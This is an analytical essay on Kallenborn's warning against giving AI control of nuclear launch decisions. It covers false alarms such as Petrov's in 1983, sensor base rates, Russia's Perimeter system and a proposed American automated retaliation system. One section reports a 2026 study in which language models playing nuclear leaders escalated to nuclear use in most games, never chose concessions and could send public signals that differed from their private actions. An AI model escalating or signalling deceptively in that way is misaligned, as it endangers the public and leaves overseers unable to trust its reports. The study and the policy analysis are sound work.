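# Kallenborn's "Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons" and the risks of automated nuclear command

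## What Kallenborn's essay argues

*Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons*, by Zachary Kallenborn, argues against letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons. The essay appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 1 February 2022. Kallenborn writes on drone swarms and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The essay focuses on autonomous nuclear weapons, which are weapons or launch systems that can decide to attack without human approval. He warns that if artificial intelligence (AI) had such control, "all of us could be dead."

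Kallenborn's argument starts with a 1983 incident in which a Soviet computer reported an American missile attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Kallenborn imagines a machine in Petrov's place, programmed to respond automatically once its confidence is high enough, and concludes that it would have started a nuclear war.

Petrov's job was to judge a warning, and he had no authority to fire. A machine that did only his job would have passed the alarm to his superiors, who would still have had to believe it. For a false alarm to start a war by itself, the machine must also have the power to respond, as Kallenborn's imagined machine does. How strongly Petrov's story counts against a real system therefore depends on which parts of the launch process that system has taken over.

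### From a warning to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, people, procedures and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends launch orders. Satellites and radars detect possible missiles. Officers and software then assess whether the signals are missiles, how many there are and where they are heading. If the attack looks real, the national leadership decides how to respond. In the United States, that decision belongs to the president, who travels with the "nuclear football", the case that allows a president to authorise a launch. A launch order then has to reach the crews who carry it out.

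Carter (1985) pointed out that deterrence depends on a country being able to send retaliatory orders to its weapons after losing its capital and its normal communications. A proportionate reply also requires leaders who know how much damage the attack has done.

An American failure in June 1980 shows how the early stages connect. Borning (1987) traced it to a single faulty chip in a computer that carried the results of sensor analysis from NORAD, the North American air defence command, to other headquarters, including the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The command posts received conflicting indications of an attack, and staff called off the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. Three days later the fault recurred, and bomber crews again went to their aircraft and started the engines. Nobody had decided to launch anything on either day, but the hardware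 fault had caused part of the force to start getting ready, while people later in the process still had time to notice that something was wrong.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation describe a person's role in such a process as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can only stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts by itself and nobody can approve or stop its actions.

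A state can automate each stage to a different degree. Software might sort the sensor data with nobody checking it while only a president can order a launch, so "human in the loop" means little unless the stage is specified. It also matters how much the person can do at that stage. If software assesses the warning, recommends a reply and leaves the president five minutes to decide, the president is in the loop but has no time to check the assessment, so approval may add very little. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) reports this worry about military systems already used to identify and select targets, where people may lack the time and autonomy to assess what the AI recommends.

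Researchers for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. The interviews raised the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other new technologies can undermine the information that human relies on. Kallenborn imagines the extreme case, in which a single machine handles both assessment and response with no human involved. This is the most clearly objectionable case, but probably not the most likely.

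### The cost of a mistaken launch

Kallenborn's machine fires when its confidence is "sufficiently high", which leaves open how high that should be. A little algebra helps. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the harm done by launching at a country that has not attacked, and *M* the harm done by failing to answer a real attack at once. Launching immediately does less expected harm than waiting only if

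*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as a delayed reply, the probability of a real attack has to exceed 99 per cent. If the two are equally bad, 50 per cent is enough. (Here *p* is the true chance of an attack given all the evidence, and a computer's stated confidence can be a long way from that.)

Both harms depend on how many weapons survive a first strike. A state that can mount a second strike, which is retaliation with the forces left after an enemy's attack, loses fairly little by waiting, so its *M* is small. An enemy with survivable forces makes *F* very large, because it could fire back after a mistaken launch. Where both sides have secure forces, the formula strongly favours waiting, and a machine whose main advantage is speed adds little. The formula leaves out deterrence, however. A government may want its rivals to believe that it would retaliate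 instantly, and the case for automated retaliation starts from that aim.

Kallenborn had addressed survivability in an earlier article. *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (Kallenborn, 2019) responded to Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson's argument that AI could not reliably find an enemy's hidden nuclear forces. They said that few images of mobile missile launchers exist to train an image-recognition system, and that such a system would struggle to tell a launcher from a commercial truck. Kallenborn accepted much of this but thought the argument was insufficient because the AI would not be working alone. Cheap drones could watch ports and chokepoints, and human analysts could check a suspected sighting against satellite images or send something to look again. For example, spotting a submarine as it left its base at Bangor, in Washington State, would greatly reduce the area of ocean to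 search.

The search would have to succeed only once, because an attacker could wait until it felt sure of where everything was. In a crisis, neither side would know whether the other had reached that point, and bombers dispersed for protection might look as if they were preparing to strike. Kallenborn expected the effect on deterrence to be "significant, but not apocalyptic".

In terms of the inequality, a government that fears for its forces assigns a higher *M* and accepts a lower *p*. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), a nuclear-armed state in this position may try to preserve deterrence by adopting launch on warning, which means firing while the enemy's missiles are still in flight. The 2019 article thus describes a motive for building the machine that the 2022 essay warns against. AI that hunts for submarines and launchers leads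 a government to believe it has less time to respond, which makes automation more attractive.

Short warning times also leave less time for human verification. In 2019 Kallenborn relied on people to verify what AI had found, and he conceded that this takes longer than the AI's processing. An attacker who chooses when to strike can wait for verification, but a defender who thinks missiles will land within minutes may not be able to.

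### Poseidon

Of the weapons under development, Russia's Poseidon comes closest to raising the essay's question in practice. The Hertie School's *Security Tech Brief* describes it as an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, launched from a submarine and powered by a small reactor. Mönch's *POSEIDON Reported to Have 2MT Warhead*, a defence trade press item, gives it a two-megaton warhead, a top speed of 60 to 70 knots and an operating depth of more than 3,000 feet.

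It is unclear how autonomous Poseidon would be. Mönch reasons that remote-control signals travel badly through water, so the vehicle would have to operate autonomously in every mode, "presumably" including nuclear attack. But the need to steer autonomously is weak evidence that it would also decide to attack autonomously. Nobody controls a ballistic missile in flight either, yet people choose its target and when to launch it. In *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, Sutton classes Poseidon as a nuclear delivery system, like some ballistic and cruise missiles. On that view, people make the decision before the vehicle leaves the submarine, and its autonomy is mostly navigation.

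Poseidon would be a fully autonomous nuclear weapon if a crew sent it out before anyone had decided to attack, and its software then decided when to strike or what to hit. How much the software would decide depends partly on the weapon's purpose. The Hertie School lists several possible roles, including securing a second strike against an opponent with very good missile defences and attacking aircraft carriers. A crew can set a coastal city as the target in advance, but a carrier group moves, so a vehicle out of contact would have to find and recognise the group, leaving much of the choice to its software. The Hertie School treats the extent of Poseidon's autonomy after launch as an open question, and Mönch calls the technical details "extremely sketchy". Poseidon is a reason to ask Russia for an explanation, but it is poor evidence that any state has already handed over the decision to attack.

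### Would a machine be calmer?

There is a serious case for using AI in nuclear command. People panic, tire and see what they expect to see, which is dangerous in a nuclear crisis. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that machine learning in NC3 could reduce human error and bias, and so help prevent egregious mistakes when the danger is greatest. The senior policymakers interviewed for Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* expected humans always to make launch decisions. The article objects that confidence in human judgement tends to assume that everyone is risk-averse and will do anything to avoid a crisis, whereas leaders differ.

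This somewhat weakens the example of Petrov. Kallenborn compares a sceptical officer with a machine that accepts its sensor data without question, but another officer might have believed the screen. An engineer could also write software that does not act on one sensor alone, or that treats a very small salvo as suspicious. The example is evidence against a machine with a single confidence threshold, but extending it to every design would take further argument.

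The 1983 false alarm happened because the computer had bad data, not because anyone panicked. Removing fear from the process would not prevent that kind of error, and an engineer can only build in grounds for doubt that somebody thought of beforehand. Rautenbach, who is sympathetic to the technology, warns that its limitations, if left unaddressed, could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, go further and doubt that AI would correct human bias at all. They think current systems could amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

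The appeal to calm seems to support giving officers a second opinion. If they are prone to panic, a system that checks their reading of the evidence could help. But human bias alone does not justify removing the officers.

### AI in supporting roles

Most of the uses of AI under discussion fall well short of launch authority. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates AI in communications and decision support as relatively low risk and advises against automating a retaliatory launch. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) sees benefits in planning and in predictive maintenance (spotting parts that are about to fail). Kallenborn took a similar position in 2019, with AI sorting through masses of intelligence while people verify the results and keep what he called "higher-order decision-making".

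AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes the obvious objection to the 2022 essay, that states will not hand launch decisions to AI. That may well be right, but AI could still be used in supporting roles, where its errors would reach a human as advice. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warned that systems that merge many sources into one picture of a conflict "may create false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. The label "low risk" therefore seems to fit maintenance scheduling better than systems that tell a president what is happening.

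### Which parts depend on the AI of 2022

Some of Kallenborn's case depends on the state of AI in 2019, when he described it as brittle and even recommended that the United States exploit the weakness by corrupting a rival's training data or broadcasting fake submarine noises. Progress since then has weakened that part of his case unevenly. A better system confuses trucks with launchers less often, but the same improvement makes it a greater threat to the hidden forces that let governments wait before launching.

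The risk of error exists even without modern AI. The computer in the 1983 incident long predates it, and a broken chip caused the American alarms of 1980. Writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that systems based on machine learning are more opaque than older ones that follow written rules, but that any computer can fail or be hacked. Opacity makes a fault harder to find beforehand. Giving any machine the final say, whether it is a relay or a neural network, is dangerous because nobody comes after it to catch the fault.

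The essay's claim that a person will judge an alarm better than a machine is the one most vulnerable to technical progress, because software may come to read warning data more accurately than any officer. Even then, there would be a reason to require human approval, since people and software tend to fail in different ways and one can catch the other's mistakes. But the person can do this only with some evidence that did not come through the machine and enough time to use it.

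## The 1983 false alarm and the ways a launch machine could fail

### The night of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that ran the country's Oko early-warning satellites. The satellites watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) describe the satellites in *False alarm, nuclear danger* as an attempt to double that time. The military had formally accepted the system into service only the previous December.

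Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer gave the alert the "highest" level of reliability. It then reported four more launches, and the message on the screen changed to "missile strike".

Podvig (2025) reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But when they looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors, they saw no launch. Radar operators told Petrov they had registered no missiles either, although his instructions were to go by the computer.

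Petrov had other reasons for doubt. He assumed that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not expect one without warning, even in a tense year. The system was new, and false alarms were a known problem. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed all 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that anything could have done so in those conditions.

According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Petrov decided that the alert was false less than five minutes after it began. He phoned army headquarters, reported a malfunction and waited. After 23 minutes nothing had exploded. Thirty years later he put the odds that the alert was real at 50–50.

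Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up, near the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues' reconstruction puts the sun, the satellite and the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in a line just as the siren sounded, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite. They call this a guess, but it fits the Soviet inquiry's reported finding that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's grazing line of sight to keep reflected sunlight out of its sensors, but near the autumn equinox that angle let clouds reflect far more of it into them.

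### How close it came to a launch

According to the BBC, Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors, and Soviet retaliation would have been "almost certain" if he had reported a strike. Podvig disagrees on both points. The computer had apparently sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, as far as the General Staff, and Petrov added his judgement that it was false. Podvig also thinks a launch was extremely unlikely whatever Petrov said.

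His reasoning rests on Soviet launch procedure. The command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces stood between Petrov and the General Staff, and each would have assessed the alarm. If the General Staff had believed it, the political and military leaders would have held a conference call and could have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and even then the leaders could have chosen not to respond. The Soviet Union had considered launching on warning in the late 1960s but decided against it, partly because its geography left too little time and partly because it expected enough missiles in hardened silos to survive. Chatham House also says that Petrov's report may have averted the preliminary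 command.

An earlier Soviet alarm lends this some support. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show a visiting party official how it worked. An alarm warning of a missile attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact, and nobody had started the launch procedure.

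Podvig's version seems better supported, though he notes that there are almost no documents on Soviet incidents, and a written procedure is only partial evidence of what frightened leaders would have done. If he is right, the machine Kallenborn imagines would have started a war only in a country that had already stopped waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating. A policy of waiting can change, and since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. This may describe a real plan or may only be meant to keep attackers uncertain.

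### Other alarms, other causes

On 9 November 1979, test data entered the live warning system at NORAD, an error later described by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. The data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when the warning proved false.

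In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a real rocket, which scientists had launched from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The next day President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident, though Podvig doubts that he did.

The reflected sunlight of 1983 and the faulty chip of June 1980 bring the total to four alarms, each with a different cause. Engineers can fix each cause once they know it. It is harder to decide how much weight to give the next alarm, whose cause nobody has seen yet.

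### How far to believe an alarm

How far an alarm deserves belief depends on the quality of the sensor and also on how often attacks happen at all. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *s* is the detection rate, the share of real attacks that set off the alarm; *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that set it off; and *p* is the base rate, the share of suspicious events that are real attacks. (In the earlier launch inequality, *p* was the probability after weighing all the evidence, which corresponds to the left-hand side here.) The top of the fraction represents attacks that raise an alarm, and the bottom represents everything that raises one.

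Suppose a hypothetical sensor examines 1,000 suspicious events a year, catches 99% of real attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. If one real attack occurs per century, the sensor will examine 100,000 events in that time, almost certainly catch the attack, and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms will be real, despite its low error rate.

The figure of 1,000 events is plausible. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's Russian forces website, cites 1,500 to 2,000 events a year in 1979 and 1980 that led American command centres to confer about a possible missile. The centres judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America.

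If the state responds only when two sensors both raise the alarm, the risk of responding to a false alarm depends heavily on whether the sensors err independently.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Harmless events that trigger it | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false positives | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Two original sensors; one repeats the other's error 10% of the time | about 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
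| Two improved sensors; one repeats the other's error 10% of the time | about 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| Two original sensors with independent errors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |

Two mediocre sensors with independent errors are more reliable than two sensors that are ten times better but share a tenth of their mistakes. Independence matters more than accuracy because independent error rates multiply, whereas a shared error makes both sensors wrong at once. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change any of these numbers.

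Designers of warning systems have long understood this. According to a US Senate report on the American false alerts, satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor while radars track a physical object, so a cloud that causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a very different angle, where the same reflection could not appear. But anything downstream of all the sensors can undo their independence, as the 1980 chip did. A single AI model that merged every source into one assessment could do the same.

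The base rate, *p*, is the least certain number in the formula, because there is no record of nuclear attacks to estimate it from and it changes with politics. If a crisis became so bad that one suspicious event in a hundred was a real attack, an alarm from the single sensor would be right 91% of the time. That is still below the 99% needed to launch when a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as a delayed reply. In 1983 Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely, while Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was cover for an invasion. Those views could have led to very different estimates of whether the same alarm was real. A machine that launches above some level of confidence must contain a value for *p*, and somebody has to choose it.

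### Too little data to train or test on

A machine-learning system learns from examples, and there are no examples of a large nuclear attack. Missile tests show what a single launch looks like, but engineers have to simulate a massive strike, and a simulation contains only what somebody thought to include. The system's detection rate for the event that matters most is therefore an extrapolation.

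False positives are easier to measure because harmless events happen all the time, but the required error rates are very low. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a sensor wrongly flags fewer than one event in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 harmless events without an error, or three years in the invented example. Showing a rate below one in a million takes three million events, or 3,000 years. Testing two sensors separately and multiplying their error rates would take fewer events, but it assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Nobody has had time to test that assumption, so engineers have to argue for it from the physics.

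Rare events also tend to be unlike the training data. The 1983 alarm came in the first September after Oko's formal acceptance, and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 was much larger than any previously launched from its site. Neither case involved machine learning, but a learned system has the same problem and can give a confident answer about an input unlike anything in its training data. Chatham House adds that neural networks' decisions are hard to explain, so an officer who doubts the output may have no way to find out what produced it.

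More capable AI helps with part of this because it can extract more from the same data. Forden and colleagues wrote that by 2000 Russia had an "enviable database" of natural phenomena from more than 15 years of observation. A good model trained on such a record would probably not mistake sunlit clouds for missiles again. But the record has less information about unfamiliar events, and in a war the attacker would try to make its missiles hard to recognise.

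### Deliberate deception

In the formula, errors are accidents that occur at a steady rate. If an adversary can influence the inputs to the sensors or the software, errors may be deliberate, and *f* is then of little use to an operator. A state would seldom want to provoke a launch against itself, but a third party might want to provoke one against it. An attacker might also want to cause so many false alarms that operators stop believing them.

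People worried about this before modern AI. In their report on the 1980 alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater feared that an enemy could feed "stray and erroneous data" into the warning system and confuse everyone who relied on it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that operators trained to expect deception may also start to doubt good information, including information that should reassure them. A mix of sensors that rely on different physics is harder for an adversary to fool, but it doesn't protect against false data inserted after the sensors have taken their readings.

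### Automation bias

Kallenborn's remedy is a person who can refuse to launch. In the table's terms, that person is another sensor, and how much they help depends on whether their mistakes are independent of the machine's. If an officer wrongly approves one false alarm in ten, an approved alarm has only a 9% chance of being real.

Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence, makes such approvals more likely. In the June 1980 alarm, for example, officers at the Strategic Air Command had data directly from some of the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. But the faulty chip was producing random numbers on their display of NORAD's analysis, and they sent the bomber crews to their aircraft. NORAD reported within about three minutes that no sensor had detected anything. Even so, 24 minutes after the first false reading, the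 Pentagon's command centre called a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off. The conference ended eight minutes later. (Borning's figure of three minutes and 12 seconds seems to cover only the opening phase.) The operators' checklists didn't include the option of deciding that the display was broken.

Similar failures happen with conventional weapons. Chatham House notes that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop.

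Petrov doubted the warning partly because the system was unreliable. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems among the factors that reduced nuclear danger, since operators expected malfunctions and read ambiguous signals with that in mind. It is therefore hard to pair excellent software with a sceptical officer, because an officer who has seen the software be right for twenty years will have learned to agree with it.

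People in an organisation at least differ from one another. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. Thirty copies of the same program would most likely all have responded the same way.

### Language models in simulated crises

The problems so far concern reading a warning, while *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examines how AI models choose a response. Payne, of King's College London, had three large language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation,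 predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that escalated the action beyond what the model had chosen.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme and the accident rule did the rest. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. (King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) attaches the 95% to nuclear threats. Both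 sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games too, so the two figures are easy to mix up.)

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline it crossed the threshold every time and won 75%. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may not stay restrained when it has only minutes to act, as it would after a nuclear warning.

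Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data on language models but little evidence about nuclear crises between humans. They expected the models to escalate because models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy. That writing is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat, and governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

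The game's rules are another reason for caution. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a model that played to win had good reason to escalate further than its opponent. The game had no human players for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. It also had no sensors, chain of command or officer to consult, and Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". The 95% is therefore a poor estimate of what any real command system would do. It is better evidence about the advice these models would give, because a leader who asked one of them for options in a crisis might have received few suggestions for concessions.

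### The case for AI in early warning

None of this shows that people do better alone. Petrov said his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey, and that the Soviet Union was "lucky it was me on shift". A safeguard is weak if it depends on who is on duty. The history of false alarms also gives some support to Rautenbach's hope that AI would reduce human error.

In most of these incidents, evidence against the alarm existed but was in the wrong place or was given too little weight. In 1983 the radars and the satellite's own picture contradicted the computer. In 1980 the direct sensor data contradicted the display, and in 1995 Norway's notice contradicted the idea of an attack. Software that compared all the sources and flagged disagreements could have helped each time within seconds, and modern AI is well suited to this task.

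The benefit is greatest when the AI is used to find reasons for doubt. It then adds to the existing checks, provided that officers can still see the separate sensor readings and not only a merged verdict. Its mistakes would also be less harmful than those of a machine with launch authority, since a state with secure forces could still retaliate after wrongly dismissing a real attack.

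## Automated retaliation in Russia and a proposal for the United States

A state can safely dismiss a doubtful alarm only if someone could still order retaliation after a real attack. In the 1970s Soviet leaders were not confident of that, because a few warheads on Moscow might have killed everyone with the authority to launch and left thousands of intact weapons without orders. Successive American presidents dealt with the same danger by pre-delegation, giving some generals and admirals advance authority to launch under set conditions. According to Blair (2014), Soviet political culture was too centralised to allow this. The Soviet Union instead dug deep command bunkers and built a "dead hand", formally named Perimeter, which was meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed the national leadership or cut it off.

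### How Perimeter works

The first public description came from Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, which drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, pieced together the later accounts for the research organisation RAND in 2016. Details differ, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff switches the system on by sending part of the missiles' unlock codes to a protected radio station. In calm periods it is normally off.
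2. Sensors look for the light, radioactivity, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion.
3. If they register one, the system checks whether its links to the leadership still work.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to duty officers in a bunker.
5. If the officers go ahead, command rockets take off from hardened silos or mobile launchers. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting launch orders, and the missiles below fire without any action by local crews.

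The Soviet military tested the chain with real missiles on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent the activating message from a mock war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow region. The station sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an unremarkable test.

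### Whether a person had to act

The fourth step is the one that matters most for Kallenborn's argument, and the people who worked on Perimeter contradict one another about it.

Valery Yarynich, a colonel who specialised in military communications, worked to perfect the system from 1984 until it went on combat duty in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman, who knew him, wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012) that the system was "partially automatic" and that a handful of duty officers would make the decision. In an interview quoted by Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman described three or four men in a buried concrete globe with a checklist. They had to confirm that the leadership had switched the system on, that all communication with the leadership had stopped, and that seismic and other evidence showed nuclear strikes. Hoffman said that Soviet planners had also drawn up a version without the men but dropped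 it as too risky.

Two other insiders spoke to John Hines, who was interviewing Cold War planners for the Pentagon. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records what they told him. In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that a fully automatic system was in place. There was "no need for anyone to push a button", although the system would be on only during a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger and that two senior officials had approved it, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it and it "was never realized". Surikov said Korobushin was the adviser who had persuaded Akhromeev to reject it.

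Some of the disagreement may be about names. If "Dead Hand" meant the automatic trigger and "Perimeter" meant the command rockets with officers in charge, then Surikov, Yarynich and Hoffman all describe the same outcome. Blair's 1993 account, in which a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic, could also fit, depending on whether the team was free to refuse. Korobushin's account does not fit, and neither does that of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official. As Rijmenants (2010) summarises Kataev's account in *Dead Hand Revealed*, the leaders remove a block and the sensors then launch the command rockets.

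It seems likely that officers had to act, since Yarynich and Surikov, the two men who worked most directly on the system, both suggest this. But the evidence is all testimony, some of it second-hand and some from an interviewer's notes, and nobody has published the documents that would settle the question.

Even if the officers had a real choice, they would have had little to base it on. Barrett notes that they would know hardly anything beyond the system's report of an explosion and lost contact. He imagines terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb in Moscow during a standoff with NATO. The officer in the bunker feels the blast, sees that the lines are dead and has about an hour to decide whether to fire at the United States. Petrov had far less time, but he could ask the radar operators. All three items on the checklist would be true, but none of them concerns who carried out the attack.

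Barrett also lists meteorites as a possible cause of false alarms, though the risk looks minor. He cites about eight asteroid explosions of a kiloton or more worldwide each year. If they are spread evenly over the globe, one should happen within 100 km of Moscow about once in 2,000 years, and the system would also have to be switched on and out of contact at the time. A deliberate attack by a third party is more worrying because it could cause an explosion and cut communications at the same time.

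### A reason to wait

The best argument for Perimeter is that it reduced the need for a hasty launch. Generals who trust a system to retaliate after their deaths can wait for nuclear explosions, which are much better evidence of an attack than a flash seen by a satellite. In the earlier inequality, Perimeter reduces *M*, the harm of not retaliating at once, and lets them delay the decision until *p* is higher.

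On this view, Soviet commanders were the people who most needed to know about Perimeter, which would help explain why Moscow kept it secret. Yarynich thought the secrecy was "utter stupidity", because a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it. He was right about deterrence, but a secret system could still have reassured the commanders.

It is unclear whether Perimeter made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on warning. Korobushin told Hines that he had mainly sought a control system that could launch as soon as the other side's missiles were detected. Even after waiting for radar to confirm the attack, the leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide, because an order took only 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Surikov went further, saying that Soviet strategy favoured striking first because well-informed leaders did not trust their forces to survive an attack.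 These claims are hard to reconcile with Podvig's account, in which the leadership had decided against launching on warning. The ability to launch quickly does not prove that the leadership planned to do so, but it suggests that the Soviet Union never relied on Perimeter alone. Perimeter also entered service two years after Petrov's false alarm, so it cannot have made a launch unlikely that night.

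Perimeter probably still exists. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, discussed it in a 2018 interview reported in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, and an American article the next year cited him as saying that the system had been improved and was functioning. This evidence is a retired general's word, and Russia benefits if others believe it. In *Delegating Destruction* (January 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz say only that the system "may still be active in some form today".

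### The case for an American system

The article that cited Yesin was *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). According to Air University, which also carries the article, Adam Lowther taught deterrence strategy and nuclear command at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

Lowther and McGiffin's argument starts from shrinking warning time. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They quote a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might not be seen until very late. An enemy who believed the president could not react in time might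 be tempted to strike first.

(They later give six minutes as the most a president might have to decide. If the missile's whole flight takes six minutes, detection and assessment use up part of that, and the president has less.)

They consider three alternatives before turning to AI. The first is to build forces and command links that can retaliate after a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. They object that this means accepting many American deaths and possibly the loss of the country's leaders. The second is to improve intelligence about an enemy's preparations and attack first, which they call antithetical to American values but perhaps better than destruction. The third is to station missiles close to Russia or China so that their leaders have equally little warning, in the hope that everyone then agrees to arms control. They credit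 this kind of pressure with producing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but expect a race for first-strike dominance if one nuclear power refuses to take part.

Their fourth option is an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs". The president would choose in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would then detect an attack, match it to an approved response and send the orders. They say this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons.

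| | Perimeter | Lowther and McGiffin's AI system |
|---|---|---|
| When it is on | In a crisis | Not stated, but guarding against surprise would require it to be on all the time |
| What triggers it | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership | Signs of an incoming attack |
| State of the leadership | Presumed dead or cut off | Possibly alive and reachable |
| Response | Launch of the remaining land-based missiles | One of several options approved beforehand |
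| Last human decision | Duty officers in a bunker, by most accounts | The president's choice, perhaps years earlier |

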